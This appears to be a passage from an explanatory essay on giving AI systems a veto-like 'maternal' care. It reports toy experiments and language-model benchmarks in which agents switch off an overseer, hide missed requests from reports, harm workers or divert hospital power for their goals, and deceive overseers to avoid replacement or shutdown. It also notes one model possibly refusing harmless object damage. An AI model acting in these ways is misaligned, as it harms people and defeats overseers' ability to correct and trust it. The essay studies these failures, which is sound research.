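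A child that helps only for the thanks is an example of instrumental care. In a simple choice between helping and working, the child ignores a thirsty person's request once the reward for its own task exceeds 3. A penalty of 10 for ignoring the request raises this threshold to 13, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 1,003. Balogh also tried multiplying the value of harmful actions by a fraction. A single extra reward of 36 is enough to offset the reduction when the fraction is one half, and about 34 million is enough when it is one millionth.

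The veto instead decides which actions are allowed before the child's own reward counts for anything:

1. A fixed list grades what happens to the person. A missed request gets 0.2, poisoning gets 0, and anything harmless gets 1.
2. A learned measure grades each action the child could take. It looks ahead, and assigns the grade of the worst outcome that the child could not be sure of avoiding afterwards.
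3. The child may take only actions graded 0.5 or higher. If there are none, it must take one with the highest grade available.
4. Among the allowed actions, it takes the one it values most.

If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, giving it to the person scores 0. Working first scores 0.2, because it harms nobody yet but leaves only one step, and replacing and delivering the water takes two. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed, however large the reward for working.

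This design puts the reply about omitting cues into practice. The child's own reward isn't used to train the measure, which receives only a description of the situation, such as whether someone needs help, how much time is left and how the action relates to that person. It doesn't receive names, because an earlier version that had learned two people's names failed another person in a quarter to a third of cases.

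In the main test, Balogh trained the child with two people, removed the mother, moved the child to a world with four people and raised the child's own reward from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at about 0.012 events per step, the lowest rate possible in that world. An earlier version, which learned only from immediate outcomes, failed the criteria set for it in advance, and one run in five kept missing requests it could have met. When Balogh removed the veto from that version, three of the five runs were still poisoning people at the end of the first phase in the larger world, although their measure correctly graded poisoning as harmful.

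Later learning could also damage the measure. Balogh trained three networks on a further task designed to blur the difference between harmful and harmless speech. Without protection, two of them then forbade every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. When a rule rejected any update that would spoil a required judgement, the networks did no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

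The veto is meant to stop anything like hunger from affecting care. In mothers, hunger does affect care, so if the veto succeeds, it does so by departing from the parental model.

### Where the veto stops working

The guarantee holds only if the designer has correctly and completely described the world's harms and consequences. Balogh's water world needs 27 roles (types of situation and action), and two small additions are enough to make them fail.

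In one addition, two people can be thirsty at once. The old measure covers only one of them, so under it the child may do some work first when there is just enough time to serve both. In the other addition, the water can run out, and under the same measure the child may give the last dose to somebody who hasn't asked for it. In nature, a second dependant and a limited supply also make parental care conditional. The design can handle either addition with more roles, between 31 and 37 in these examples, but somebody has to think of them beforehand.

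Where the measure gets its information also matters. Balogh gave two children a way to hide a missed request. The child whose measure learned from reports hid missed requests at almost every step and did 0.264 harmful acts per step, while the reports showed none. The other child's measure followed the person's actual condition, and its harmful acts stayed at the unavoidable minimum.

The guarantee also assumes that nothing tampers with the veto or with the rule that protects the veto from later training. A different experiment gives some reason to worry about this. When the child could switch off the mother during training, and the reward was 6 for its own task and 3 for helping, it often switched her off in all five runs of each version in which a harmful proposal ended the child's turn. To prevent this, the reward for helping would have to be at least about 82 per cent of the reward for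 the child's own task.

Balogh has no general proof that the child would keep the veto if it could remove it. Hinton's claim that AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct is therefore still unproven, even in a world this small. Permanence would also not always be good, because the same protection would preserve a mistaken judgement.

### Tests of models under pressure

Language models have no list of 27 roles, so researchers can only observe what they do when protecting people conflicts with another goal. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) had models act as managers who chose between harming people to meet a target and protecting them but doing worse. In one scenario, a method that raises a farm's yield causes minor injuries among the workers. Some scenarios add that the system will be shut down if it misses its target. In a parallel set, the harmful option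 damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

| Model | Chose not to harm people | Chose to damage objects for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks like the most caring of these models, but it may have been avoiding anything that sounded harmful rather than protecting people in particular. It also declined to damage the furniture in 87 per cent of cases. The models that harmed people rated the harmfulness of the options much as humans did, so they did not act out of ignorance.

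GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose harm more often when the promised benefit was 50 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. All the models chose it less often when more people would suffer. A concern about harm that is weighed against benefits would produce both patterns. The size of the benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their concern may have worked something like a veto, ruling out harm whatever the benefit, or they may have given harm too much weight for a 50 per cent benefit to outweigh it.

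*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to simulating hunger. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid that, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per simulation when power was scarce. It also did so 19.7 times when every agent had enough to survive without taking anything, so scarcity explains only about a third of its grid use when power was short. The behaviour of five of the eleven models changed significantly with the supply of power.

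In the same study, after agents tapped the grid, the program told them they felt guilty, and after they cooperated, it told them they felt satisfied. Under scarcity, this cut Qwen's taps to 6.9. Putting the same ideas in the instructions beforehand cut them only to 20.8, and some agents then planned to do harm first and make up for it later. The simulated guilt made care less sensitive to scarcity, but care still depended on conditions.

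Longer tests reveal failures that a single question would miss. In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 multi-turn scenarios. In 51 of them, the system could save people only by giving up its own existence, and the models put people first about 75 to 90 per cent of the time. They did much worse in 52 scenarios where a system could avoid replacement or restriction by deceiving its overseers. With video as well as text, GPT-5 behaved acceptably in 62 per cent of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12 per cent. Failures came at the fifth step on average, and many models that had first chosen to protect people stopped doing so as the pressure grew.

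GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which could have favoured it. But biased judging can't fully explain its results, because GPT-5 scored best in the deception scenarios on a measure that depended only on how each scenario ended.

It is less clear whether the models treated any of this as real. Human raters gave the *ManagerBench* scenarios involving harm to people 4 out of 5 for realism, but the forced choice between two options is artificial. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, but in 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The victims were other agents, not people, and the percentages suggest only six trials of each kind. If so, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

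A model's choice is also weak evidence of its motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* notes that choosing to keep running in its test does not show that a model aims to preserve itself. The model might be continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine that fights for its life. The models in the table and the two simulations date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

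A more informative test would hold the harm constant and raise the model's own gain over a wide range, using tasks the model had no reason to think were tests. If the model weighs concern for people against its own gain, harmful choices should become common above some level of gain, whereas if that concern works like a veto, they should stay equally rare. Even the second result would show only that the model's care held up to the largest gain offered.
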